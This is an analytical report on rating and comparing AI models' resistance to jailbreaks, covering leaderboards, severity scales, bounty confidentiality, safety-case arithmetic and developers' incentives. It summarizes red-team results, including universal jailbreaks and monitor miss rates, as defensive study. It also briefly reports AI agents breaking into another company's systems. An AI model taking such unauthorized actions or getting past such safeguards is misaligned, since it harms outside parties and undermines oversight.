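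To judge robustness, a buyer needs test results that name the models and come from a tester independent of the companies it ranks. The attacks should also resemble those a determined person would try. MLCommons states in *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* that the benchmark uses artificial prompts and doesn't test sustained conversations. A good grade means only that a model seems no riskier than a reference group of available models. Conley and Chang argue that HarmBench and other widely used benchmarks also rely on single prompts, and so understate the risk from an attacker who keeps trying.

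Ratings go out of date quickly. Davies measured a rise in jailbreak time from 10 minutes to seven hours over six months, so a buyer relying on a year-old rating could easily choose the wrong company. Testers also have to attack every model in the same way for buyers to compare them. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* points out that developers usually compare a new model with their own previous one. That comparison shows whether the model has improved, but not whether a competitor's is safer.

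Realistic attacks and fair comparisons are hard to combine. An expert who adapts to each model's weaknesses behaves like a real attacker, but two experts may get different results from the same model. A fixed set of attacks, like FAR.AI's, tests every company's model the same way but leaves out adaptive methods.

### Public leaderboards

Two ratings from December 2026 address some of these problems. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a Safety Index to help users and decision-makers choose a model. The index combines four public tests with one that Artificial Analysis developed, which checks whether models still refuse under common attack techniques. A model earns points for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones about the same kind of harm, with refusals counting for more.

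The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, and Artificial Analysis has left more sophisticated attacks for later versions. A high score is therefore evidence that a model resists familiar tricks, but not that it would withstand an expert's attacks.

Gray Swan, an AI safety startup, collects its attacks by paying people to break models in public competitions. In November 2026, 4,508 participants made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8% succeeded. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* uses attacks from these competitions to test new releases. It gives the chance that one attempt gets past a model's safeguards against helping with chemical or biological weapons:

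| Model | Chemical | Biological |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 5.7% | 6.2% |

Even low rates like these add up over repeated attempts. If attempts were independent and nobody was banned, 50 tries would get past Astra's chemical safeguards at least once about half the time, and past Neon's about 95% of the time. Gray Swan did find that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

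Both ratings have ties to the industry. Nvidia and Microsoft helped Artificial Analysis write the list of risks behind its index, and industry partners first identified the harms. They could therefore influence which harms count, even if they have no say over the scores. Gray Swan developed 12 benchmarks with Nvidia but says it pays for its public tests itself and controls what it publishes. Its November competition gives this claim some support, because Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was the easiest model to break.

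A buyer may also consider only the tests relevant to its own business. iAfrica reports that two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, resisted prompt injection better than any competitor. Prompt injection harms the company that deploys the model. On the test of chemical misuse, which harms outsiders, attempts against Neon succeeded about four times as often as attempts against Astra. The two results come from different Gemini models, so the contrast is only suggestive. Still, a business worried about hijacked agents could reasonably prefer Google and never check the chemical results.

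Leaderboards can also contradict one another. 0DIN's *LLM rankings*, compiled for security teams, rated GPT-5.4 the riskiest model because 36% of attacks on it succeeded. Conley and Chang found that only 2.7% of single prompts succeeded against the same model. 0DIN uses attacks that researchers have already confirmed, which probably explains much of the difference. 0DIN also lists Grok as the most frequently jailbroken model family of the past six months, while F5 Labs ranks the newer Grok 4.7 third for security. A developer can advertise its best result, and a buyer without expertise can't easily tell which test matters.

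The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies instead of models. For its Summer 2026 Safety Index, a panel of outside experts assessed each company's safety practices, including how it handles reports of flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report the grades for risk assessment: C+ for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, D+ for Meta, and D− for xAI, now called SpaceXAI. A C+ means "uneven validity or elicitation" and "little external input".

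Google got the same grade as two companies whose models withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks, although the same attacks produced hundreds of universal jailbreaks in Google's model. The grade isn't wrong, because it measures how well a company looks for danger. But a company could raise its grade by opening a reporting program without making its models any harder to break, so buyers can't substitute the grade for attack tests.

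### Grading a single jailbreak

News of a jailbreak doesn't help buyers much if they can't tell whether it is serious. After the export controls on Claude Fable 5, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale with five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below it.

Graders add up scores on four axes:

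- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools.
- Breadth is how many different targets or tasks it works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to turn it into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain it.

If the capability gain is zero, grading stops and the jailbreak gets CJS-0. Otherwise, graders may raise the calculated level but not lower it. For example, they might raise it when a narrow technique exposes one critical flaw in widely used software, or when the developer will need a long time to fix the weakness.

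Anthropic maintains that Amazon's researchers got nothing from Fable that other models couldn't provide. If so, the jailbreak that led to the model's withdrawal would apparently rate CJS-0. Measuring a jailbreak against what attackers can already do is sensible, but Anthropic had an obvious interest in a scale that rates such cases leniently. Outsiders would have more reason to trust the scale if someone other than the affected developer assigned the scores.

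In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported nonprofit, released a similar proposal called the Jailbreak Rating Framework. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI; xAI is not a member. Kumari writes in *Explained* that the framework is meant to give developers a common way to judge attempts to bypass cybersecurity safeguards. Neither scale yet covers biological or chemical weapons.

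The Forum's framework gives four scores from zero to three. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the lowest and highest scores, which are enough to grade some invented cases. Suppose a researcher discovers a technique that makes a model as useful for hacking as it would be without safeguards. It works for two separate tasks, finding software flaws and writing malware. The researcher needed specialized equipment to discover it, and only an expert can make it work. Later, someone posts a program online that lets any novice use it. The last column of the table shows an unrelated trick that is public and easy to use but gives attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere.

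| Score | Technique while private | Same technique after publication | Popular trick with no gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Capability scope | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of deployment | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of discovery | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Simple total | 6 | 12 | 9 |

Simply adding the points would make the harmless trick look worse than the private technique. The framework avoids this by using the capability gain to limit how high or low the final rating can go, so the trick should end up at the bottom despite its nine points. The technique's total doubles when it becomes public, although the model hasn't changed.

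A score of zero also depends on what else is available when the graders assign it. A jailbreak's score could fall to zero because a competitor released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. The score fairly measures how much danger the jailbreak adds, but it is a poor measure of how well the first developer protected its model.

The Forum is taking comments until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on the framework before then. Even a finished scale would grade jailbreaks rather than models, so to compare developers, a buyer would also need to know how many severe jailbreaks testers found in each model, how hard they looked, and how long the fixes took.

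### Reporting channels and confidentiality

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that outsiders have no reliable way to tell developers, let alone the public, about jailbreaks they find. They found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered any concrete route for reporting them. Both companies pay outsiders for CBRN jailbreaks through bug bounty programs. Researchers must be accepted into the program, sign a confidentiality agreement and submit the jailbreak for grading by criteria they can't see.

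Anthropic's confidentiality agreement forbids participants to discuss even repaired jailbreaks without the company's consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers every prompt, answer, finding and message. It is also unclear whether researchers may warn another developer whose model has the same weakness.

These terms make it hard for a buyer to check a developer's claims. The company can advertise thousands of hours of testing, while testers who broke the model need permission to say so. Failures do sometimes become public, as when Anthropic disclosed that participants had found a universal jailbreak in its first classifiers, but the terms let the company decide whether to disclose them.

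Developers also grade the reports themselves, despite their incentive to play down a successful attack. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that companies use inconsistent standards, so a jailbreak that is a top priority for one might hardly interest another.

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude jailbreaks from their programs for reporting security flaws, if they have such programs at all. Under xAI's bounty rules, people should report problems with its models to a safety email address. Barton-Cooper's report about a chemical weapon went to that address and got only an automated reply.

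Google says a disclosure program isn't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long-term work across several disciplines. It relies instead on reporting tools inside its products. Google has a point, since developers can't always fix a model as neatly as a line of code. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some defenses can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples.

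They also tried Google's tools. One lets users mark an answer as unsafe, but users get no acknowledgment and can't track the complaint. The other is a legal form on which Google says it may take no action. Neither has a place to describe a method that works on hundreds of requests. Serious problems should be easier to report, even if Google is right that repairs are slow.

Some secrecy protects the public, because a jailbreak published before a fix is ready gives criminals a working tool. The *AI Security Leaderboard* leaves out details for this reason. FAR.AI sent developers the full version before publication and offers it to governments, safety institutes and established researchers, but not to ordinary customers.

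Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep prompts and harmful answers confidential but let researchers describe their findings in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem or a deadline has passed. In conventional software security, such deadlines typically gave companies a few months. Deadlines are riskier for jailbreaks that take longer to repair, since even a general description might help a skilled attacker. Indefinite secrecy is also risky, because researchers who dislike the terms may publish on social media instead. Anthropic has warned that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious researcher could sell a jailbreak on the black market.

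In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse, modeled on a center at Carnegie Mellon University that has coordinated reports of software flaws since 1988. The clearinghouse would grade jailbreaks, notify every affected company and later publish how many jailbreaks were found in each model, how severe they were and how long they took to fix. In July 2026, researchers from several universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the Carnegie Mellon center, but the tool depends on developers choosing to respond.

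Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models and would benefit from easier access and freer publication. But his criticism of the confidentiality terms doesn't depend on trusting him, because the companies wrote those terms. Statistics from a clearinghouse would be more useful to buyers than a list of severity grades, provided they also showed how much effort testers put into each model.

### An experiment with AI lemons

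Even a good rating will change the market only if buyers use it. *When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a simulated market based on Akerlof's "market for lemons." Each of the 330 participants made 30 decisions, such as whether a hotel review was genuine or whether to approve a loan. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones, the lemons, 15%. Every correct answer earned 30 coins.

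Some participants saw only the systems' names. Others saw an accuracy label, which was high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons. A smaller group also saw the quality of the training data, which was enough to identify every lemon. The researchers also varied how many of the ten systems were lemons.

| Lemons among ten systems | Chance that a system with a high label was good | Extra correct answers per ten decisions from the label |
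|---|---|---|
| 3 | 88% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 67% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 25% | 0.3 (could be due to chance) |

With nine lemons, for example, three of the lemons and the only good system had high labels, so a participant who picked one of those four at random had a 25% chance of getting the good one.

The labels helped people avoid bad systems when they used AI, but didn't lead them to use it more often. Even an incomplete label was useful as long as lemons were not too common. Participants who could identify every lemon got about three more answers right out of ten than those who saw only names. But they handed over just 58% of their decisions, even though the one good system was right 90% of the time. Evidently, people don't automatically follow a rating, even a completely reliable one.

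A safety rating that covers only simple attacks resembles the accuracy label. Both robust models and models with merely reputation-adequate safeguards pass. The rating is a good guide if most of the models that pass are robust, but it may give buyers false confidence if few are.

The experiment probably overstates how much a rating would help with jailbreaks. Participants lost money when they chose a lemon, and they found out after each decision whether the answer was right. A business that chooses a poorly defended model may neither lose money nor find out when the safeguards fail. Erlei and colleagues also kept prices fixed and used simulated systems, so they couldn't test whether disclosure would make sellers improve their products.

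### Whether buyers and developers respond

Disclosure has changed sellers' behavior in other markets. Erlei and colleagues cite research showing that prominent hygiene grades drew customers to cleaner restaurants and improved hygiene. But diners have a personal reason to read the grades, because a dirty kitchen can harm them. Voluntary ratings may also leave out weaker products, since makers of healthier food tend to publish nutrition information while makers of unhealthy food often don't.

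In theory, buyers should be able to identify the worst sellers because they don't publish their scores. If the best company publishes its score, the next best has to publish too or buyers will assume the worst, and the same pressure then applies to each company below it. This works only if buyers notice which companies haven't published and care about the score. Outside testers can avoid this problem by rating every model they can reach, whether or not its developer agrees.

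Developers sometimes respond to outside tests. *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that after FAR.AI disclosed its tests of harmful persuasion, newer models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic attempted it much less often, with drops of more than 50 percentage points in some cases. The timing suggests that disclosure helped, although the companies may already have been working on the problem. Kowal and colleagues found that later OpenAI and Anthropic models improved further, but Google's improvement didn't last.

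xAI made the improvement in biology between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5 before FAR.AI published the AI Security Leaderboard, so the ranking can't have caused it. Gray Swan tested newer Gemini models with different attacks, so its results can't show whether Google improved after its poor result in July. A fair test of the ranking's effect would repeat FAR.AI's original attacks, along with some new ones, on later models from all four companies.

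Ratings do not necessarily influence purchases, though Artificial Analysis evidently expects buyers to want its index. Its listed partners include Cisco and CrowdStrike, which sell security products to businesses. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require its Minimal Standard in public-sector procurement. Such a rule would help even if officials knew nothing about jailbreaks, since they would only have to check whether a model had passed. It would also reward developers for preventing harm to outsiders, a protection most private buyers have little reason to pay for.

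Insurers face a harder problem because they would need to know how much a better score reduces the claims they pay, and victims can rarely trace misuse to a particular model. An insurer might reasonably give a discount for resistance to prompt injection long before it gave one for resistance to weapons jailbreaks, because prompt injection can directly cost the policyholder money.

If ratings start to affect sales, developers will train their models to score well. Hospitals and doctors reacted to public report cards partly by avoiding risky patients, according to research that Erlei and colleagues cite. A developer could similarly improve its score by refusing anything that resembles a test question. Artificial Analysis' index makes this less rewarding by including harmless requests, but developers can still train their models on the four public tests in the index. Gray Swan keeps its test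 questions private so that they don't end up in training data.

Training to a broad test can still produce real protection. The known techniques FAR.AI uses combine into more than 100 million possible attacks, too many for a developer to block one by one. A developer that wanted to pass reliably would need defenses that work on whole classes of attack. But GPT-5.6 Sol passed all of FAR.AI's tests, and experts at the UK AI Security Institute still broke its safeguards. If buyers rewarded only a passing grade, developers would have a commercial reason to stop copied attacks but not to do the additional work needed to stop an expert.

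## Why some developers invest beyond what reputation requires

Anthropic and OpenAI did far better in FAR.AI's attack test than Google and xAI, although all four sell to much the same customers and have reason to fear bad publicity. Something else must explain at least part of the difference. Possible causes include the companies' own safety rules, the chance to sell a model they would otherwise withhold, staff beliefs, relations with governments, and the law. A good explanation should predict which companies have strong safeguards and which harms they guard against. The cause also determines whether the investment would survive stronger competition.

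### The companies' own thresholds

Anthropic and OpenAI have written policies that tie safeguards to what a model can do. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, AI Safety Level 3 was meant for models that could significantly help people with a basic science education obtain, make or use CBRN weapons. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* rates models as High or Critical in several risk areas. OpenAI promises not to release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risk, and a Critical model needs safeguards even during development.

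In biology, a High model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. In cybersecurity, a High model removes bottlenecks that keep attackers from working at scale. A Critical model can, without human help, either find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop exploits for them, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems.

| Designation | Model | Main safeguards | What the company delayed or restricted |
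|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3, May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, jailbreak bounty, over 100 controls against theft of the model | Help with biological weapons |
| High biology, July 2025 | ChatGPT agent | Two-stage checks on all traffic, account bans, jailbreak bounty | Detailed help with risky biology, until a program for vetted customers was ready |
| High cyber, February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Two-stage monitoring, penalties for repeated misuse, identity checks | Full API access |
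| Critical cyber, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Stronger refusal training, stricter limits for risky accounts, monitoring of the model's own actions | Parts of development and release; advanced cyber work limited to testers |

The first three designations were precautions. Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed Level 3 and said it might later remove the protections. OpenAI had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent or GPT-5.3-Codex had reached High. A company that cared only about its reputation would have little reason to pay for such protection before knowing it was necessary. Warning the public that a model may be dangerous also advertises its capabilities, but a company could issue the warning without building the safeguards.

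Some of the delay to Astra came from OpenAI's effort to prevent its own models from taking unauthorized actions, rather than from work on jailbreaks. OpenAI paused certain training for two weeks after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and it held back a larger training run until August 28.

The thresholds predict fairly well which harms developers guard against strongly. Anthropic states that its Level 3 measures do not address non-universal jailbreaks or misuse unrelated to CBRN weapons. When Opus 4 launched, its classifiers covered only biological weapons. This fits Davies's finding that one model's biology safeguards took far longer to break than its other safeguards.

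OpenAI's High cyber designation came seven months after its High biology designation, and its cyber safeguards still seem weaker than its biology safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 hours to develop a universal cyber jailbreak for GPT-5.3-Codex and six for the later GPT-5.5. The institute's methods were also improving, so the shorter time doesn't prove that the safeguards failed to improve.

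Thresholds are less useful for explaining why companies differ. Google, Meta and xAI have also published safety frameworks, so having a framework evidently doesn't guarantee strong safeguards. How strong they are depends largely on what a company accepts as sufficient.

### Launching with known jailbreaks

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes a case where the company accepted known weaknesses. Red-teamers spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks of the monitor that controls whether users see answers about cybersecurity. They found six that worked on all six test prompts and 14 that worked on at least four. Other red-teamers spent 2,151 hours checking the monitor's coverage and found 132 dangerous prompts or answers it had missed.

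OpenAI promised to fix the jailbreaks but decided that, given their nature and its other safeguards, they should not block the launch. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, concluded that the safeguards were sufficient. The group relied on an internal report that OpenAI withheld, partly because the details could help attackers, so outsiders can't check the decision.

OpenAI was stricter about biology. OpenAI says in its safety report on ChatGPT agent that red-teamers with relevant doctorates made 16 submissions that exceeded its risk thresholds. Before launch, it fixed each problem or decided on review that the content was allowed. It also patched all seven universal attacks the UK institute had found.

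Legitimate business may explain some of the difference. On a deliberately difficult test, the cyber monitor caught 88.8% of dangerous answers, but only 24.1% of the answers it flagged were dangerous. The biology monitor caught 83.8% on its own difficult test, and 64.7% of what it flagged was dangerous. The tests differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests OpenAI would have to refuse more harmless requests to make its cyber safeguards equally strict.

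### Turning attack cost into a deployment decision

Clymer and colleagues, several of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, propose a more explicit way to decide whether safeguards are sufficient. They recommend that a developer write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system's risk is below a stated limit. Their example works as follows:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represent the steps toward one kind of harm.
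2. Red-teamers try to get the requests answered, and the developer records how long this takes. Whenever the system would have banned a red-teamer, the developer adds the estimated time needed to get around the ban.
3. Experts estimate how many novices attempt the harm each year, how long they keep trying, how much damage a success would do, and how likely success is with and without the model.
4. The developer combines these figures to estimate how much risk the model adds.

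The yearly risk is:

attempts per year × damage per success × average chance of success

The safeguards reduce the chance of success by using up the attacker's time. If an attack takes *r* requests and the attacker can make *Q* a day, it takes *r*/*Q* days on an unprotected model. Safeguards add *E*(*r*) days, so the attacker needs *r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*) days to reach the same chance of success, and some people will give up before then.

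Suppose 10 novices a year each spend 60 days on an attack that would do $1 billion of damage. Each novice's chance of success rises by one percentage point every five days with an unprotected model, compared with every 30 days without any model.

| Situation | Chance of success after 60 days | Expected harm per year | Harm added by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 2% | $200 million | – |
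| Model without safeguards | 12% | $1.2 billion | $1 billion |
| Safeguards triple the time needed | 4% | $400 million | $200 million |
| Safeguards quadruple the time needed | 3% | $300 million | $100 million |

If the developer's limit is $150 million of added harm, it can't launch with safeguards that triple the attackers' time, but it can with safeguards that quadruple it.

The developer keeps testing after launch. If it expects the risk to exceed the limit, it has a month to repair the safeguards or restrict access. In one of Clymer and colleagues' simulations, risk exceeded the limit three months after a universal jailbreak appeared, so a month was fast enough. A month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone do serious harm within days.

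Clymer and colleagues call their calculation a toy model with highly uncertain inputs. It assumes attackers are novices with less than $30,000, which excludes the state-sponsored group that used Claude for espionage. The method would be hard to apply to OpenAI's decision to launch GPT-5.3-Codex, because skilled groups are a large part of the cyber threat.

A safety case gives robustness commercial value because a developer can launch its model if it makes the model hard enough to attack. Once the model's risk is below the accepted limit, however, the developer gains nothing from making the model harder to attack. A developer that also sets the limit can raise it instead of improving the safeguards.

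### Selling a model that would otherwise stay private

Under a rule like this, a developer can't sell a model without safeguards. Anthropic applied that reasoning when it sold Claude Fable 5 with strong filters and reserved the less restricted Mythos 5 for trusted organizations. Anthropic says it accepted more false positives to make Fable 5's other abilities widely available.

Whether such safeguards are profitable depends on what the developer would do without them. Suppose a new model would bring the hypothetical $20 billion developer $4 billion a year, half of it from customers switching from the company's older models. Strong safeguards would cost $200 million a year to run, and their refusals would reduce the new model's sales by a tenth.

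| Choice | Change in yearly revenue after safeguard costs |
|---|---|
| Withhold the model | $0 |
| Sell it with strong safeguards | +$1.4 billion |
| Sell it without them | +$2 billion |

A developer willing to sell the model unprotected loses $600 million a year by adding the safeguards, while one that would otherwise withhold the model gains $1.4 billion. This can be true even if both have the same customers and the same fear of scandal. It could explain much of the difference between companies, but it doesn't explain why some are unwilling to sell an unprotected model.

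The condition-of-sale motive also correctly predicts which harms developers guard against most. It is strongest where a new model has dangerous abilities that older ones lack, which is why Anthropic could let the less capable Opus 4.8 answer cyber requests that Fable blocked. It gives developers no reason to strengthen safeguards against hate speech, which even weak models can write.

The motive doesn't apply to open-weight models, because users can remove their safeguards. The developer of a dangerous open-weight model has to either release its abilities to everyone or not release the model at all.

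### Fewer limits for vetted customers

Developers can recover some of the business they lose to strict safeguards by relaxing the safeguards for customers they have checked. Anthropic exempts organizations from certain classifiers if it has an established relationship with them and has verified their legitimacy, basic security and record of following its rules. It continues to monitor these organizations and can reinstate the classifiers.

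OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) describes a broader program that began with GPT-5.3-Codex. Logged-in users had the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, but frequent users of those abilities had to verify their identity to keep them. The program allows penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis. OpenAI offered a more permissive version by invitation, along with $10 million in credits for defensive work.

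OpenAI was more careful about automated use of GPT-5.3-Codex than about use through ChatGPT. Goldman (2026), in *OpenAI’s new model leaps ahead in coding capabilities*, reports that paying ChatGPT users could use the model immediately, while developers had to wait for full API access, which would have let them run it at large scale.

Such programs help the customers whom over-refusal hurts most, so a developer can set strict defaults for everyone else without losing as many security companies as customers. In return, the customers in these programs give up some privacy. They have to identify themselves, and OpenAI warns in its developer guide that trusted access does not automatically come with zero data retention.

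Vetting also creates a weakness, since a criminal who steals a trusted account or works for a trusted company faces fewer obstacles. Monitoring reduces this risk, but the developer has to judge from the customer's behavior whether the work is authorized.

### Staff beliefs and recruitment

Some developers may be unwilling to sell unprotected models because their leaders and employees fear catastrophic misuse. Delaney and colleagues note that reducing large-scale AI risks was an important motive for the founders of Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI. This is consistent with Anthropic and OpenAI giving biological weapons priority over offensive content, and with Anthropic launching Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked.

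But founding motives don't predict Google's poor result in FAR.AI's test. Google has owned DeepMind since 2014, and the beliefs of DeepMind's staff may carry less weight inside a much larger company, though this is only a guess.

The need to recruit and keep staff could turn these beliefs into a financial incentive. Delaney and colleagues expect a reputation for safety to help a company attract talented staff. AI researchers can judge safeguards better than most customers can, and employees see the internal test results, so safeguards that merely look good would have trouble satisfying them. If losing a few leading researchers would delay a model by months, keeping them could be worth more than the $200 million that strong classifiers cost.

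No one has measured how many researchers choose an employer for its jailbreak safeguards, and pay and interesting work probably matter more to most. Companies that compete harder for researchers have to pay more attention to what researchers want, but Delaney and colleagues warn that companies may also become more profit-driven as the financial stakes grow.

### Relations with governments

Government testers have directly improved some safeguards. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute had early access to ChatGPT agent and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI gave the UK testers unpublished information on ChatGPT agent, including its monitors' reasoning, which helped them find weaknesses an ordinary attacker might have missed. They worked through four rounds of attacks and repairs.

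Cooperation with governments predicts which harms get attention, since officials worry far more about weapons and cyberattacks than about rude replies. It is less useful for predicting which companies do well on safeguards. Davies says his team has worked with most of the leading developers, but he found large differences between them.

A desire to please the US government also doesn't explain Anthropic's behavior well. The company refused the Pentagon's contract terms while investing heavily in safeguards, and the Commerce Department put export controls on Fable only after Anthropic had built most of its defenses. Those controls may affect what developers do next, but they can't have caused investments made in 2025.

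Government pressure doesn't always favor safety. When Anthropic loosened its policy in February 2026, it complained that the political climate had moved toward competitiveness and economic growth and that safety had little federal support, according to Firstpost. By June the same government was withdrawing a model over a jailbreak. A company can't plan years of investment around government priorities that change that quickly, which may be why Anthropic wants strong rules that apply equally to all leading developers.

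### Law and liability

Several laws now cover safeguards against catastrophic misuse, but they are partly based on what companies were already doing. Company frameworks served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research center GovAI.

Since January 2026, SB 53 has required large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. The RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Since August 2025, the EU AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them against attack and reduce systemic risks. The European Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

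For the hypothetical developer, a $1 million penalty is trivial next to the $200 million yearly cost of strong classifiers. The largest EU fine would be $600 million. If the developer cared only about EU fines, the classifiers would break even by lowering the yearly chance of that fine by about 33 percentage points.

The timing suggests the law was not the main cause of the early investments. Anthropic activated Level 3 in May 2025, before California passed its law or the EU's duties began. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent about two weeks before the EU's start date, so it may well have prepared with the new duties in mind. But the same duties applied to Google and xAI, whose safeguards remained weak a year later.

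By Shavell's reasoning, liability should most affect companies that can afford to pay large damages. Google is far wealthier than Anthropic or OpenAI, so if fear of lawsuits explained the differences in robustness, Google's model should have been the most robust of the three. FAR.AI found that it was the least robust. Liability may still make each company more cautious, but it doesn't explain the ranking.

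### Google, Meta and xAI

Meta was not in FAR.AI's test, so its robustness is harder to judge. The five companies can be compared on two voluntary steps: whether they signed the EU's code of practice, which sets out ways to comply with the AI Act, and how they receive jailbreak reports.

| Company | EU code of practice | Route for reporting jailbreaks | Universal jailbreaks found by FAR.AI |
|---|---|---|---|
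| Anthropic | Signed | Bounty for CBRN, open program for cyber | 0 |
| OpenAI | Signed | Bounty for CBRN | 0 |
| Google | Signed | Feedback tools in its products | 249 |
| xAI | Signed only the safety chapter | Email address | 448 |
| Meta | Declined | None for jailbreaks | Not tested |

Paying people to find jailbreaks distinguishes the strong performers from the weak ones, but signing the code does not. A bounty program could improve robustness, because each report gives the developer new material for retraining its classifiers. It could also indicate that the company already cared enough to look for failures. Four tested companies are too few to separate these explanations.

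Google is the hardest case to explain. It has expert staff, ample money, a published framework and a strong interest in protecting its name, so nearly every motive would lead us to expect better safeguards than FAR.AI found. Perhaps Google thought its model's abilities were not dangerous enough to justify stronger safeguards, or relied on monitoring that FAR.AI's count of jailbreaks didn't measure.

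xAI is easier to explain, since it sold permissiveness and kept its safety team tiny. Meta differs because it has long released open-weight models, for which robust filters can't be a condition of sale. Its refusal to sign the EU code and its lack of a reporting channel suggest less interest in outside scrutiny, but only an attack test could show how strong its safeguards are.

### What competition did to Anthropic's pledge

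Anthropic originally promised to pause development and deployment if a model approached a new safety level before the company had adequate protections, but it removed this promise in February 2026. Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Semafor reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both suggested that no company could slow down alone without help from regulators.

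Anthropic now promises to match or surpass its competitors' safety efforts and to delay development only in narrower circumstances. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also provides for a public safety roadmap and regular risk reports, some with outside reviewers. An appendix lists commitments that depend on what competitors do.

Anthropic did not weaken its jailbreak safeguards after the change. Four months later, it launched Fable 5 with its strongest protections yet and still kept Mythos 5 from the public. Cost may explain why Anthropic kept the safeguards but dropped the pledge. A pause would cost the hypothetical developer the $1.4 billion a year that the new model would earn with safeguards, while narrow weapons classifiers cost only $200 million. Competition should therefore lead developers to drop promises to pause before they drop filters, and to weaken the broad cyber and biology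 blocks before the narrow ones.

Even so, losing the pledge makes investment in the strongest safeguards less certain. Those safeguards were worth $1.4 billion to the hypothetical developer only because it would otherwise have withheld the model. If it becomes willing to sell the model with weaker protection, the strongest safeguards are once again a cost. A competitor could push it to do so by selling an equally capable model with fewer restrictions. OpenAI expects many models with strong cyber abilities, including open-weight ones, to become widely available soon.

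When OpenAI published its current safety framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is now rewriting the framework, which could make it stricter or looser.

Anthropic and OpenAI have tied their standards partly to what competitors do. As long as they remain the leaders, each gives the other a reason to keep its safeguards strong. If one relaxes its safeguards, or a less careful company takes the lead, both could use the same policies to justify doing less.
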